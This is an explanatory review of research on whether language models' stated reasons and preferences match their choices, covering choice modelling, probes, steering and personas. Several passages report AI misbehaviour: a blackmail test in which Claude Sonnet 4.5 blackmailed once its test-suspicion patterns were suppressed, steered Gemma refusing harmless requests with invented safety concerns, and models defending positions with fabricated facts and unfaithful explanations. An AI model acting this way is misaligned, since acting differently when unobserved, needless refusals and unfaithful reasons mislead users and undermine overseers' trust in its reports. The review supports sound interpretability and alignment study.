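When a model answers "tell" and gives honesty as its reason, a researcher can test that reason without access to the model's activations. The researcher varies the details of the dilemma, estimates from the model's choices how much weight each detail carries, and compares those weights with the stated reason. The weights show only an as-if preference, but an internal preference for honesty should show up in them because it would affect the model's choices.

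### A small example

Suppose the researcher varies whether the friend can still act on the truth and whether the news would hurt her mildly or badly. That makes four versions of the question, and the model answers each one 100 times.

| Can she still act on it? | How much would it hurt? | Runs ending in "tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Mildly | 83 |
| No | Mildly | 69 |
| Yes | Badly | 31 |
| No | Badly | 17 |

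A logistic choice model adds up the effects of the details on the log-odds of "tell":

ln( P(tell) / P(keep quiet) ) = β₀ + β₁ · useful + β₂ · mild

Here "useful" is +1 if the friend can still act on the truth and −1 if she can't, and "mild" is +1 if the truth would hurt mildly and −1 if it would hurt badly. The log-odds in the four rows are 1.59, 0.80, −0.80 and −1.59. Making the truth useful raises them by 0.79, and making it mild raises them by 2.39. Each variable changes by 2, from −1 to +1, so β₁ is 0.39 and β₂ is 1.19. β₀ is zero.

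In the first version, the model usually answers "tell". Suppose it says the most important detail was that the friend can still act on the truth. The fitted driver is instead the mildness of the news, which contributes 1.19 towards "tell", while its usefulness contributes only 0.39. In the table, "tell" falls from 83 runs to 69 if it's too late to act, but to 31 if the news would hurt badly. The stated reason affected the answer, but it wasn't the main influence.

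The weights depend on the contrasts the researcher picks, so comparing "mildly" with "moderately" would probably give a smaller β₂. They are also averages, so if the language model combines several outlooks, as the mixture model described earlier assumes, a single set of weights may fit none of them.

An accurate report of the weights would also be the same in every run of one prompt, because all the runs start from the same state. In the original example, the reason changes with the verdict, so neither explanation can be a full report of the model's weights, though each could still name one of two real influences. But in the 17 "keep quiet" runs of the first version above, neither detail can explain the answer, because both favour "tell". If the model's explanation in those runs is that the news would hurt too much, it cites a detail that made the answer less likely.

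### Predictable choices and partly accurate reasons

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) applied this method to choices between two drugs, two policies or two software options. They tested four families of models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, with and without extended thinking. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on each of four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so the models always faced a trade-off.

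The researchers fitted a logistic model to each language model's choices on 400 problems in each theme, then predicted its choices on another 100. They showed every problem in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and of the options, and sampled each version three times.

They coded the ratings as −1, 0 and 1. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two ratings, and the fitted driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted choice. Suppose one drug is better than another by one level on efficacy, which has a weight of 0.8, and by two levels on safety, which has a weight of 0.5. Efficacy contributes 0.8 and safety contributes 1.0, so safety is the driver despite its lower weight.

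As prompted, the language model chose an option and then named the single most important attribute, so its reason came after its answer. In a new conversation, the same model rated how decisive each attribute was, without choosing between the options.

| Theme | Choices predicted | Fitted driver named after choosing | Fitted driver rated highest in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% | 63.3% |
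| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% | 54.1% |
| All | 80.4% | 61.0% | 61.3% |

The choices clearly weren't random. But a rule that weights all four attributes equally predicted 69.2 per cent of them, and fitting the weights added about 11 percentage points. Much of the fitted weights' accuracy therefore comes from models preferring good ratings to bad ones.

Freedman and Toni hold that a model behaves as if it had rough priorities among the attributes it is given, but can only partly put them into words. They call this "superficial belief", after the philosophical view that having a belief means showing stable patterns of outward behaviour. On their account, these outputs are neither arbitrary nor the expression of a fully articulated belief.

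The 61 per cent figure probably understates how well the models reported what drove their choices. Freedman and Toni compared the attribute the model named with the driver of the choice they had predicted for the model, but about a fifth of the time it chose the other option. In those cases, naming an attribute that favoured its actual choice would count as a mismatch. If the models always named such an attribute in those cases, they named the predicted driver in about 76 per cent of the rest.

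In a separate analysis, the researchers compared the attribute the model named with the driver of the option it chose. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42 per cent of cases in the quarter where the two largest contributions were closest, and in 11 per cent in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Models therefore usually name the right attribute when one clearly dominates.

The models may also have understood the question differently. In the new conversations, GPT-5-mini without extended thinking gave a positive score to nearly nine in ten attributes on which the two options were tied, although a tied attribute can't affect the choice. It seems to have been rating how much each attribute matters in general. A model might likewise give safety as its reason because safety is usually important, even when the two drugs barely differ on it.

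Still, the fitted driver was the better guide to what would change a choice. In 314 cases where the stated and fitted drivers differed, Freedman and Toni removed each driver from the prompt in turn. Removing the fitted driver changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36.0 per cent. Some choices would have changed anyway, since across the study two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27 per cent of the time when only the sampling and the order of presentation varied. The stated drivers may therefore have had little effect of their own in these cases.

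Removing an attribute also changes the wording, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that even deleting a comma can change a model's output. It recommends measuring this sensitivity separately. Comparing the two drivers partly avoids the problem, because both edits remove the same kind of text.

Extended thinking raised the match rate in every theme for three of the four model families. For GPT-5-nano on policy, the rate rose from 55.4 to 75.0 per cent. This fits the construction reading, which predicts a better match when models reason before they choose, though thinking might also help a model keep track of the options. In the fourth family, Ministral, the thinking version named the fitted driver less often, and its choices were harder to predict.

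The models were no better at naming the attribute that drove a choice right after making it than when they rated the attributes in a new conversation. We would expect this if both answers came from a general sense of which attributes matter. That sense could reflect how much weight the model itself gives each attribute, or what people usually write about drugs and policies.

Two other studies also find only a partial match. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks models for their top three factors and tests each factor in two ways. The first removes the factor and checks whether the output changes. The second keeps the factor, removes the other changeable information, and checks whether the output stays the same. The factors models named weren't reliably the three strongest on either test. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations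 mention, and finds explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

### The cost of a missed diagnosis

A model can also be asked to state its priorities as numbers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. In each case the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked for the probability, p, that the patient was ill. Each option then has an expected cost:

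- diagnose the illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule it out: p × cost of a missed illness
- defer: cost of deferring

They fitted the costs that best explained each model's decisions, using the random utility model that Buchanan and Foster applied to token scores. They also asked each model what costs it would use.

A model's stated preferences can conflict with its decisions. Suppose its decisions fit penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring, but its stated penalty for a missed illness is 10. If a patient has a 10 per cent chance of being ill, the fitted penalties favour ruling the illness out, which has an expected penalty of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for deferring and 0.9 for diagnosing it. With the stated penalty, ruling it out has an expected penalty of 1.0, so the model should defer.

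The table gives the share of real decisions that each set of costs matched.

| Model | Stated costs, in general | Stated costs, for the case | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high thinking | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The models tended to describe missed illnesses as worse, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied. Many people would expect a careful doctor to stress missed illnesses, so the reports may be based more on medical writing than on the models' own decisions.

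This comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. But they had only three costs to adjust, so that advantage is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 with minimal thinking. Llama shows hardly any gap when it states its costs for a particular case.

A simple habit can also produce a good fit. In some settings the models almost always deferred, which a deferral cost near zero predicts well. That fit provides little evidence about how the models compare the two kinds of error.

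The fitted costs also changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added each model's own probability estimate from another conversation, the models became more decisive, as though deferring had become more costly, even though the estimate added no new facts about the patient. If a model's implied costs depend on whether the prompt includes its own estimate, a question about its costs has no single correct answer.

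### Models trained to have known weights

The strongest evidence that models can report how heavily they weigh each factor in a choice comes from a study where the researchers set the weights themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. The researchers drew five weights for each character at random from −100 to +100, one for each attribute of the options, and the character always took the option with the higher weighted total. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.

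After this training, Plunkett and colleagues fitted weights to the models' new choices. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the intended weights fairly well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without having them state a choice. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the fitted ones.

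| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the models were trained on the correct weights for half the characters and then reported the weights for the other half. Plunkett and colleagues put the highest correlation found in people at about 0.80.

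The trained models couldn't have guessed the weights from the prompt, because Macbeth was as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. They couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices either, because choices and reports never appeared in the same conversation. When the original models answered the same questions, their reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights.

This comparison includes no other models besides the originals. A different model that hadn't seen the training choices would presumably do no better than the originals, because nothing in the question reveals the weights. That argument doesn't apply to preferences a model already has. Plunkett and colleagues also asked about 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for whom the models could rely only on their existing ideas. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation from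 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. But another model with similar ideas about Jean Valjean might have predicted these weights just as well, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't test this.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that a trained model predicted its own outputs better than other models could. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its reply and then describing it, without any information about why it would reply that way.

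A model could also reach a correlation of 0.54 without detailed information about the weights. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, as the intended ones were, a model that reported only whether each was positive or negative would reach a correlation of about 0.87. The trained models' reports may mainly reflect which way each attribute counts, rather than how much it counts. In the friend's dilemma, honesty obviously favours "tell", and the open question is how much honesty counts compared with kindness.

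Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may instead have made the models tend to describe the weights correctly, as a side effect. Such a report would still count as faithful.

They asked for the weights without asking for a verdict, so the models had no answer to justify. The same approach would suit the friend's dilemma. A researcher could ask the model in a new conversation how much weight it gives to honesty and kindness, then compare its reply with weights fitted to choices like those in the first table.

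### Drivers that researchers might not think to test

Fitting can only reveal drivers that the researchers included, and Freedman and Toni included only four attributes in their fitted model. When they replaced one with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the language models named it in at most 0.3 per cent of cases, and it was the fitted driver in at most 1.6 per cent.

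In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked at 29 features, many of which few people would offer as a reason for a choice. They had models choose between pairs of numbers, baby names or fictional cities, using 50 wordings of the question, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the range across five models.

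| Feature | How often the item with more of it won |
|---|---|
| Larger number | 70–79% |
| Name starting with a vowel | 60–76% |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 65–75% |
| Name with more soft sounds, like those in "bouba" | 53–62% |

Because features often occur together, the researchers also built pairs that differed in one feature and were otherwise as similar as possible. Weights fitted to the original choices predicted the results of the new comparisons, with a correlation of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names.

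Wording and order also affected the models' choices. When asked which name or city it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in the alphabet. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name the prompt listed first 82 per cent of the time.

Blumer and colleagues also gave the models' thinking texts to another model, which listed the factors mentioned and ranked those behind the final decision. For names, the decisive factors often included sound, cultural associations and how modern a name seemed. The last of these is close to a measured driver of the models' choices, since recently popular names tended to win.

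This check doesn't establish how often models mention a starting vowel when it affects their choice. It used an older list of names than the one used to calculate the win rates. Blumer and colleagues also told the second model to count a factor as decisive only if it described the chosen item, which makes the reasons fit the choices better than they otherwise might.

A vague reason can still be right. If a model's stated reason for preferring "Olivia" to "Grace" is that it "sounds warmer", the starting vowel may be part of what makes it sound warm. But if the model recommended telling a friend the truth more often when the friend was called Olivia than when she was called Grace, an explanation that discussed only honesty would leave out the effect of the name.

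### Whether a reason is enough to predict the answer

An explanation can include something that influenced the answer and still leave out too much to account for it. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test this by having the model write alternative inputs based on its explanation. In the friend's case, the model might explain "tell" by saying that friends deserve honesty, then write other dilemmas that fit this explanation. The explanation is sufficient if the model answers "tell" to nearly all of them, but it left something out if the model often answers "keep quiet".

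Nguyen and colleagues find that models' explanations are generally insufficient. Sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size, its accuracy or how much its answers varied. There is therefore little reason to expect explanations from larger models to be sufficient, or to expect insufficient explanations only on questions that a model answers inconsistently.

They also prove that sufficiency can depend on which alternative inputs are included. "Friends deserve honesty" might predict the answer well for dilemmas about minor embarrassments, but badly once the set includes dilemmas about a dying friend.

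An explanation can be true but insufficient, because a short reason usually leaves a lot out. An explanation that copied out the whole prompt would probably be sufficient, because few other inputs would fit it, but it wouldn't identify which detail mattered.

### What a model can put into words

Some drivers may be missing from a model's reasons because the model can't easily report them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic released in July 2026, looks for the internal representations that its Claude models can talk about. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes, then or later:

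J = average of ( ∂h_final / ∂h_layer )

Here h_layer is the list of activations at that layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, from which the model computes its token scores. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it reflects what the activations generally incline the model to say, not their role in one text. The lens gives a ranked list of words for any point in a text. The researchers call the patterns behind these words the J-space.

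Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a test of whether reports depend on these patterns. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" was at the top of the list. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", Claude named rugby instead.

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and Claude is less able to report the rest. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude named the language as French, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A stated reason could be wrong in the same way if it came from one representation and the choice came from another.

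When the researchers removed the J-space, Claude still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before but lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. A quick choice between two options might therefore depend largely on processing the model can't easily describe. The tests don't establish this, because they measured ability rather than preference.

Something that drives a model's choice can also be in the J-space without appearing in the reply. In a blackmail test similar to the one described earlier, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the ordinary test, but it sometimes did when the researchers turned off the patterns linked to suspecting a test. An explanation of its restraint that mentioned only ethics would have left out part of the cause.

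The study also found that training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect improved its behaviour even when nobody interrupted it. Removing the patterns this training had added to the model's J-space largely reversed the improvement. At least after this kind of training, the values a model would state if asked can help determine what it does.

The lens can miss some of what drives a choice, because it mostly detects concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers describe it as an incomplete approximation. A word on its list also shows only that a concept is active, not how much it affects the choice. "Honest" and "kind" might both appear while the model reads the friend's dilemma just because the question is about both. To find out how much each affects the verdict, researchers could weaken the pattern for one concept at a time, measure how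 much the odds of "tell" change, and compare those changes with the weights the model reports.

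## Whether the preferences show up outside the explanations

If a leaning towards honesty helps produce the answer "tell", it should affect more than that answer and its explanation. The model might also point out a flaw in a business plan the user is proud of, or decline to write a glowing reference for a bad employee. But a model could learn to praise honesty whenever someone asks about it and do neither. Forced choices and the reasons given for them aren't enough to distinguish a preference from this habit. If the same leaning also shapes the model's effort, advice or actions in other conversations, that is independent evidence of a preference.

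### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, looked for this support in five unnamed frontier models. They asked each model which entity it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs of 72 entities that could receive donations. They also had each model rank 36 of the entities in a single reply. The two methods gave very similar orders, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical orders.

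They then measured other behaviour in separate conversations, without telling the models to act on their preferences.

| Behaviour | Models that favoured preferred entities | Correlation with preference in those models |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | 5 of 5 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among entities | 5 of 5 | 0.80–0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give donation advice | 5 of 5 | 0.57–0.83 |
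| Answering reading questions more accurately | 2 of 5 | 0.55 and 0.64 |
| Refusing reading questions less often | 1 of 3 | 0.69 |
| Succeeding at multi-step tasks with software tools | 0 of 5 | – |

The high correlations in the advice results are weaker evidence than they look, because they may only show that the models gave the same answer to two nearly identical questions, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" The donation prompt also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues say may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

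The refusals are better evidence, because a refusal isn't an answer to a question about preference. The reasons for refusing also varied with preference, though they didn't mention it. Three models called the choice a personal decision in 51 to 61 per cent of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities, and in 96 to 99 per cent of those involving the most-preferred quarter. Appeals to neutrality fell from 27–30 per cent to 1–2 per cent. However, controversy could explain both the ranking and the reasons, if the models preferred uncontroversial entities and cited neutrality when an entity was controversial.

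For the reading questions, the prompt described a competition in which correct answers would win money for a named entity. The models' preferences had a tiny effect on accuracy, even where the effect was statistically significant. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for its least-preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for its most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Another model tended to do worse for entities it preferred, but on the larger set of questions this did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

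The multi-step tasks came from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. None of the models did significantly better for its five favourite entities than for its five least favourite. But this test could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on reading questions. Each side of the GAIA comparison had 1,325 attempts, with 53 tasks run five times for each of five entities. If each attempt had an even chance of success, luck alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 percentage points.

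Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak link between preferences and performance. Training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs a task done. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text that are strong enough to affect how a model ranks a list but not much else. They also note that their study shows only correlations. In the friend's case, a model might favour honesty when giving advice and still proofread a deceptive letter as carefully as an honest one.

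### Working for a preferred outcome

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests more directly whether models try harder for outcomes they rank highly. The researchers first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. They then asked the models to write persuasive essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations. The prompt described a competition and the good that would come of doing well. This promised outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking.

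A panel of three other models compared the resulting texts. None of the seven models reliably wrote better for outcomes it preferred, on any of the four tasks.

Preferred outcomes didn't raise the quality of the models' writing above the baseline, even though the models had room to improve. When the researchers told them to use the greatest possible care, the panel reliably chose the results over the baseline. The researchers had picked writing tasks on which a strong plea for effort helped, because it made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding.

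Larger gaps between the preferred and less preferred outcomes didn't clearly produce larger gaps in writing quality either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake.

The models did respond to some outcomes. Their writing was worse overall when success would fund something plainly harmful, such as research into weapons aimed at an ethnic group, even after the researchers excluded refusals. This makes it unlikely that the models ignored the outcomes in the prompt, and suggests that an aversion to harm can affect their effort. The researchers think training probably produced this aversion, but a trained aversion can still be an internal preference.

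*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* concludes that the rankings don't reveal "desires" that motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal. The results support this for these models and tasks. They are weaker evidence against internal preferences in general, because a preference can decide which option a model picks without making it work harder. A doctor may have strong political views and still treat every patient equally well. In the friend's dilemma, a leaning towards honesty only has to affect the advice, not how well the model writes it. An instruction to take great care also tells the model what kind of text the user wants, which a promised donation doesn't.

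*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a closer link between what models say and what they do. Models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks and tended to choose the ones they rated higher. Their ratings also correlated strongly with effort and performance. But because the tasks differed, models might have given high ratings to tasks they do well, without motivation improving their work. The incentive study avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome. The two findings are compatible if models respond to the kind of work but not to what it will achieve.

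### Choosing which task to do

Choosing a task is closer to acting than giving an opinion about charities is. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety and behaviour, reports tests in which the model chose between pairs of tasks. Its clearest preference was against harmful tasks. It had a weaker preference for tasks that let it choose what to write, and a slight one for easier tasks over harder ones. The topic made no measurable difference. Anthropic describes the aversion to harm as robust and consistent across the model's self-reports and its behaviour.

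A follow-up gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 the five tasks that Opus 4 liked most and the five it liked least, along with "do nothing" and "do anything you like". In one version the models replied freely, and in the other they had to pick an option in a fixed format. Ratings were relative to "do nothing", so a positive rating meant the model preferred the task to doing nothing.

Each rating had the same sign in both models and both formats, but the sizes often differed, and some of the differences between formats were too large for sampling error to explain. When the models could reply freely, both often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, while the fixed format required them to pick one.

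The agreement on signs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ten tasks were at the extremes of the preference scale. The liked tasks included writing a poem and designing a water filter, and the disliked ones included engineering a deadly virus. Almost any model trained to avoid harm would sort them the same way. A dilemma like the friend's is near the middle of the scale, where a change of format could reverse the result.

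The follow-up also offered the tasks in pairs. A pair's rating rose with the sum of its tasks' separate ratings, as we would expect if each task had a fairly stable value, but the fit was far from perfect. Haiku often preferred a single task to doing nothing, yet preferred doing nothing to two such tasks in a row. This needn't be incoherent, since people also get tired of chores, but it means we can't simply add up the tasks' values as if each were fixed. The models only picked tasks and never had to do them, and Haiku sometimes wrote that the choice looked like a test.

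Preferences can also differ between models from the same company. *Task Preferences*, a summary of a later Anthropic test with 3,600 tasks, lists helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty as the best predictors of what models choose. Claude Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested, whereas Opus 4 had slightly preferred easier tasks.

Tagliabue and Dung, in *Probing the preferences of a language model* (2025), compare what models say they prefer with what they choose in a virtual environment. Slama and colleagues cite this as an example of AI welfare research that tests whether verbal preferences correlate with choices. The comparison is useful because a model can act in such an environment without being asked for its opinion. Suppose the friend's dilemma came up there as a message that the model could pass on or withhold. If the model said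 it favoured honesty and then withheld the message, its stated preference would look like a habit of answering. If it passed the message on, we would have better evidence of a preference, especially if the earlier conversation was no longer in its context.

### Finding a preference in the activations

Behaviour in other settings can show that a preference is widespread, but researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it represents one option as better. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and had them choose which to complete. They used these choices to fit a value to each task, then trained a linear probe to estimate the values from the models' activations at the end of each task's prompt.

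The probe's estimates correlated with the fitted values of new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations for that topic's tasks were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on a separate program's encoding of the text did worse in both models, so the activations held information about the choices that the text-only probe did not find.

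Gilg and colleagues then changed what the model favoured while keeping the task the same. In one test, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography, and versions differed only in one sentence, such as whether the character loved or hated talks about AI. When that sentence expressed liking instead of dislike, the probe's estimate rose more for the matching task than for any of the other 49 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

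In another test, they asked Gemma to play a cruel villain and showed it replies that carried out harmful or harmless requests. The table shows how much higher each probe scored the harmful replies.

| | Usual assistant | Villain |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text alone | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the first probe scored the harmful replies higher when Gemma played the villain. If it had only been detecting harmful content, its scores should have stayed roughly the same. But the reversal didn't occur in Qwen, or in Gemma when the researchers read the probe at the end of the user's request instead of the end of the reply. The text-only probe could also reverse in other cases, such as when the researchers prompted the model to lie and used the probe to score true and false statements.

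To steer Gemma's choices, the researchers added the probe's direction to its activations at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. At the highest strength they report, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99 per cent of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1 per cent of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

This avoids a problem with the earlier experiments that steered yes-or-no answers, where the vector was still active as the model wrote its answer. Here the researchers applied the vector only to the task descriptions and ran every pair in both orders, so a push towards one letter can't explain the result. A similar test for the friend's dilemma would be to add the vector at the words "tell her" in the question and see whether "tell" becomes more likely.

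The probe tests whether a state in the model represents one option as better, and steering tests whether that state causes the choice. Together they are more direct evidence of an internal preference than any number of forced choices. Neither result is conclusive. Gilg and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on how much a task stands out in the prompt, and they chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results.

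The size of the steering effect also depends on the experiment and the model. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the same project, describes the effect as weak but statistically significant. In the later work, steering was strongest at layer 23 of Gemma, while the probe's readings generalised best at layer 32. The steering methods the researchers tried had no comparable effect on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than it predicted Gemma's. So Qwen contains information about value, but nobody has yet shown that this information drives its choices.

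### Steering the choice and the reasons together

If a preference produces both the answer and the reasons, changing it should change both. Gilg and colleagues give examples of steering changing the reasons on open-ended requests. When they steered against the direction, Gemma refused harmless requests and made up safety concerns. When they steered along it, Gemma turned down work as beneath it. Its stated willingness on a scale from 1 to 10 went from 0 to 12. Both numbers are outside the scale, which suggests that steering pushed the model beyond its normal range. These are selected examples, so they don't show how reliably the reasons change.

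Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, measured the change in reasons systematically. They asked models whether they supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which the activations varied most. In Qwen 2.5 14B, a statement's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decision. They then steered the model along this direction while it evaluated disputed claims, such as whether aliens have visited Earth. The model wrote its reasoning before its conclusion.

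Steering moved both the position taken in the reasoning and the conclusion in the intended direction, with fitted effects of 0.47 and 0.79 respectively. The model often defended its new position by choosing different facts. On a question about frogs and toads, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their biological relationship when steered towards "yes". It also invented facts. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". In all eight models tested, steering against the truth produced more arguments that fitted their conclusion but rested on something false.

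This supports part of the competing-preferences reading, since one internal state can shape both the reasons and the answer. It also supports part of the rationalization reading, because the model wrote whatever would justify the position it had been pushed towards. These parts can both be true if the model first forms an evaluation and then builds a case for it. The case would be unfaithful whenever it cited a consideration that did not affect the evaluation.

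It is less clear that the direction represents a preference. Lu and colleagues found that it was closely aligned with a direction that separates true statements from false ones, so they interpret it as a mixture of "good" and "true". In the friend's dilemma, steering along it might make the model agree with "You should tell her", but also with "You should keep quiet" if the user proposed that instead. The model would then be agreeing with whatever the user proposes, not showing a preference for honesty. However, steering also changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", where there was no statement to agree with, and it had no significant effect on choices such as "apple" or "banana".

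If steering changes both the choice and the reasons, it may still have affected the reasons only by changing the answer. For the friend's dilemma, a researcher could check by inserting "keep quiet" as the model's answer, so that the answer can't change, and then adding the preference direction at the words "tell her". If the explanation became more reluctant, or gave more space to what the friend loses by not knowing, the preference would be affecting the reasons without changing the answer. If the explanation stayed the same, the reasons probably depend on the answer alone.

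Even a clear result wouldn't explain the conflict between honesty and kindness, because the preference vector gives each option one overall score, which can't distinguish conflict from indifference. To find two competing preferences, researchers would need to identify separate directions for honesty and kindness and show that steering along each one changes the choice.

### A preference or a role

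The preferences researchers find may belong to the persona the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues took the probe trained on the usual assistant's choices and applied it to six other personas. They created these with instructions in the prompt, and they included the villain, a mathematician and someone who hates effort.

The villain's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's, at −0.15. If the probe had only learned what the assistant likes, its predictions for the villain should have been wrong more often than right. They correlated weakly with the villain's own preferences, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. For every other persona, too, the probe's predictions matched the persona's preferences better than the assistant's preferences did. Steering with the assistant's direction moved the rate at which the six personas chose the boosted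 task from about 5 to 95 per cent on average. It could also make the villain choose harmless tasks over harmful ones.

This suggests that the personas favour different things but represent what they favour in partly the same way. An actor playing a miser might similarly use an ordinary sense of "good for me" to work out what the miser would do. The researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underneath all the personas. Personas may also share less when they are created by training rather than by a prompt. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe predicted the sadist's preferences no better than chance.

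The assistant that gives advice about friends is a role the model plays. A leaning towards honesty can be an internal preference while that role is active, even though it can't be assumed to survive a change of role. If the user asked the same model to answer as a tactful diplomat and "keep quiet" rose from 40 runs to 90, the original leaning towards "tell" could still have been real, but it would have been specific to the assistant role.
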